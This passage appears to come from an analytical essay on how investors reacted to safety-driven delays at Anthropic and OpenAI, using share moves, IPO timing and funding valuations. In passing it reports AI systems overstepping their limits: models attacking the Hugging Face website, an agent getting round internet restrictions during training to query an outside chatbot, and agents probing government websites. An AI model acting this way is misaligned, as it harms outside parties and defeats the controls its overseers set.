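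Investors may have taken the rumours as a sign that Anthropic's models were ahead of everyone else's. Shares in two large security companies, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, rose 10.1% and 8.3% on 30 November, which would make sense if investors expected businesses to spend more on protection soon. But the rumours could also have frightened investors, and Amodei's statement that there had been no security incident would then have relieved them.

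Only $4.83 of the $14.57 rise had happened by the opening bell. Investors in a heavily traded share usually act on simple news within minutes, so the remaining two-thirds probably owes more to index buying and the general recovery than to the delay. Still, the essay ran to more than 4,000 words, and some investors may have needed the morning to decide what they thought of it. The rise at the opening isn't a clean measure either, because it reflects everything investors had heard over the weekend.

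### What the rise does and does not rule out

The delay did not visibly deter buyers. If it had cut Anthropic's value by 15%, other factors that day would have had to raise it by about 36% to reach the closing price, which is hard to believe even for such a volatile share. This counts against the strongest version of the pressure claim, that investors punish any lab that slows down.

A small cost could easily have gone unnoticed. If the shares typically move 6% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, roughly in line with the other days in the table, it would take more than 50 similar announcements to distinguish an average loss of 1.6% from no loss. The 30 November price may well include the estimated $23 billion cost of a six-week delay, offset by larger gains from other news.

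The rise doesn't show that investors reward safety either, since they could have welcomed the announcement for other reasons. A delay on safety grounds suggests that the next model is powerful enough to need one, which might have appealed to investors who had just heard the encryption rumours. Amodei was also asking Congress to make every leading lab wait, which would cost Anthropic's shareholders much less than slowing down alone.

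A reputation for caution could plausibly raise a lab's profits by attracting skilled researchers, who are scarce and expensive. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. He says those companies take much more interest in the practice once a few recruits have done this.

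Critics publicly challenged that reputation in November. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its market debut. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The delay may have helped Anthropic retain safety-minded staff, which shareholders would have reason to like, but there is no evidence that people bought the shares on 30 November for this reason.

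### How much Anthropic gave up

The delay did not affect models already on sale, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out ten days before the IPO, according to techtrenches.dev. Models less than six months old have recently supplied most of Anthropic's revenue. If this continues, the November models could support sales until about May, and shareholders would see little effect of the delay in the accounts before then. This fits the Wedbush analyst's view that a short delay would not materially affect revenue.

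A six-week delay still matters, though. METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press. At that pace, a six-week delay forgoes about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025. Customers can also switch to a competitor. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* cites data from the payments company Ramp in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accounted for about 13% of companies' AI spending and Claude Fable for 8%.

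Anthropic had also held back some internal and commercial releases, which Amodei said led to "costly delays", according to TVN24's *Anthropic wstrzymuje premiery nowych modeli AI*. He gave no figure for the cost.

The 14-day rule is a much smaller restriction. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), finds it almost absurdly inadequate. He supposes that once AI systems are improving themselves, six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a dangerous level of capability. Waiting 14 days each time would then add only 84 days. The rule also exempts alignment, security and safety research, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Investors have little reason to mind a restriction this small, so a calm response to it is weak evidence of how they would respond to larger ones.

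An earlier delay was longer and may have set the company back more. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that it had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead, according to techtrenches.dev. Investors were still willing to fund the company during the delay, and its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May.

This is better evidence of investors' tolerance than the share price on 30 November, because Anthropic was asking investors for $65 billion while it held the model back. But its quarterly revenue rose from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion over the same three months, and investors might have been less patient with the same delay at a lab whose sales were flat.

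By November, Anthropic could go for a while without its investors' patience. It confirmed the six-week delay eleven days after its $81 billion IPO, and shareholders who disliked the news could sell their shares but could not take money back from the company.

### OpenAI's pauses and postponed listing

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, after its models attacked the Hugging Face website in July. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, says the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. According to TheWrap, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around that time.

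In late September, OpenAI announced a wider pause, saying it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent, a model acting on its own, had got round internet restrictions during training on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Within days, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

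Altman had also put off OpenAI's IPO, for which the company had filed confidentially in June. He told Fortune on 11 September that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). He said OpenAI felt no pressure to list and ruled out doing so in 2026.

Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, also quote Altman as saying he was happy to be able to do the safety work "as a private company". That suggests he expected the work to be harder with public shareholders, and he knows more than most people about what investors ask of a lab. However, Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after listing. Its founders hold most of its votes, so they may have less to fear from public shareholders than Altman does.

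Safety may not have been the only reason to wait. Reports in August had already said that the IPO might slip to 2027, and OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. A company in that position might prefer to list later even if none of its models had escaped, and safety is a more flattering reason to give than weak finances.

Postponing an IPO also affects investors differently from postponing a model. OpenAI can keep selling its products in the meantime, so its value won't necessarily fall, but investors have to wait longer to sell their shares on an exchange. The main drawback for OpenAI is that it cannot raise money from the public. It had to go back to private investors, who can negotiate over the price.

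### Why OpenAI's funding round shrank

OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then cut its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to a Financial Times report relayed by MarketWatch. It is doubtful that investors were punishing caution, even though the cut came within weeks of the September pause. Bloomberg reported the original target on 29 September, when both training pauses were public and the news of the shelved model was a day old, so OpenAI evidently still hoped for $1.4 trillion after those events.

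Lost time alone doesn't explain the size of the cut either. The fall from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion is 10.7%. At a required return of 15%, OpenAI would have had to put everything off for almost ten months for delay alone to cause a fall that large. Even at 25%, it would have taken about six months. The August pause lasted two weeks, and by early December OpenAI had released a newer model than the one it had shelved, GPT-6.2.

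Investors had more obvious worries. MarketWatch mentions concern about OpenAI's valuation and ability to raise cash. The company's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion. At that rate, $30 billion would last just over eight months, and $20 billion would last five and a half.

Investors could compare OpenAI's valuation with Anthropic's. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted count, or about 18.5 times its run rate of $81 billion. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly grown in two months, according to the Wall Street Journal report that *Anthropic-Aktie* cites. A valuation of $1.4 trillion would have been 28 times that run rate, and even $1.25 trillion is 25 times. The comparison is rough because the companies may calculate run rates differently. OpenAI's first investors in the round paid on 6 November,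 before Anthropic set its final price, but expectations for that price had been falling since August.

The California attorney general's lawsuit came too late to explain the lower valuation. Rob Bonta sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had failed to contain experimental AI systems adequately, which OpenAI disputes. By then OpenAI had already collected $11 billion at the lower valuation. Those investors could have guessed that the Hugging Face attack would have legal consequences, and anyone who invests after 16 November can take the suit into account. The suit is a cost of the attack, not of the pauses that followed. An investor who cared only about money would have wanted OpenAI to prevent the attack if prevention cost less than the attack did.

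The pauses might still have hurt the funding round by slowing OpenAI's growth. OpenAI's revenue run rate in late November was almost 20% below its target for the quarter, a gap of about $12 billion a year. The Wall Street Journal attributed this to a lukewarm reception for GPT-6.2. Outsiders cannot tell whether the interrupted training made GPT-6.2 weaker, or whether OpenAI lost customers in October because of the shelved release.

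If the safety decisions caused a quarter of the gap, they would account for $3 billion of yearly revenue. At 25 times revenue, that would be worth about $75 billion, or 6% of the company. A two-week delay with no lost customers would cost only about $7 billion. So if investors did value OpenAI lower because of its caution, the reason was probably lost sales rather than the delay itself.

Share prices dropped across the sector within hours of the Journal's report on 3 December of slow revenue growth at Anthropic's main rival. Nasdaq-100 futures fell by more than 2%, Nvidia's shares lost almost 5% overnight, and Anthropic's lost 3.2%. By contrast, a safety delay at another lab did not visibly lower even that lab's own share price. The comparison rests on one event of each kind, and overnight trading is thin.

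### What a costlier test would look like

In none of these cases did returns and safety conflict as sharply as they could. Anthropic's slowdown lasted only six weeks and followed a record fundraising. OpenAI paused after accidents, when even investors who did not care about other people's safety would have wanted the company to get its models under control. When Altman said at a conference on 18 November that "more caution, not less caution, is warranted", OpenAI was already facing a lawsuit alleging that it had not been cautious enough.

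A harder test would be a lab that delayed a finished model for six months because of a risk mainly to outsiders, without an accident or regulator forcing it to. Customers would be waiting for the model, a rival would be selling something comparable, and the lab would need to raise money before the delay ended. If investors funded the lab on the same terms as a less cautious lab with similar growth, that would show they tolerate the cost of the delay. Better terms would suggest that they value safety. If investors hesitated and the lab then released the model early, that would support the claim that investor pressure affects safety decisions.

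The share price alone might not show how investors reacted to a delay. By the earlier estimate, a six-month delay costs shareholders about 6.7% of the company's value, barely more than Anthropic's shares have been moving on an ordinary day. If daily movements settle to about 2%, a loss of that size would stand out. It would also help if the lab announced the delay on a day with little other news, and if outside evaluators could confirm the original schedule. Anthropic already has outside evaluators working inside the company, and OpenAI announced on the day of Bonta's lawsuit that it was bringing in researchers from METR and Apollo Research.

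A milder version of this test could come in January 2027, when Anthropic has to decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to start pretraining. If it extended the delay by several months, it would probably surprise investors who had allowed only for a short one. But Anthropic would still have most of its cash, so investors could do little more than sell. OpenAI will probably need new money sooner, and its revenue is growing more slowly, so another long pause there would show more about what investors will accept.
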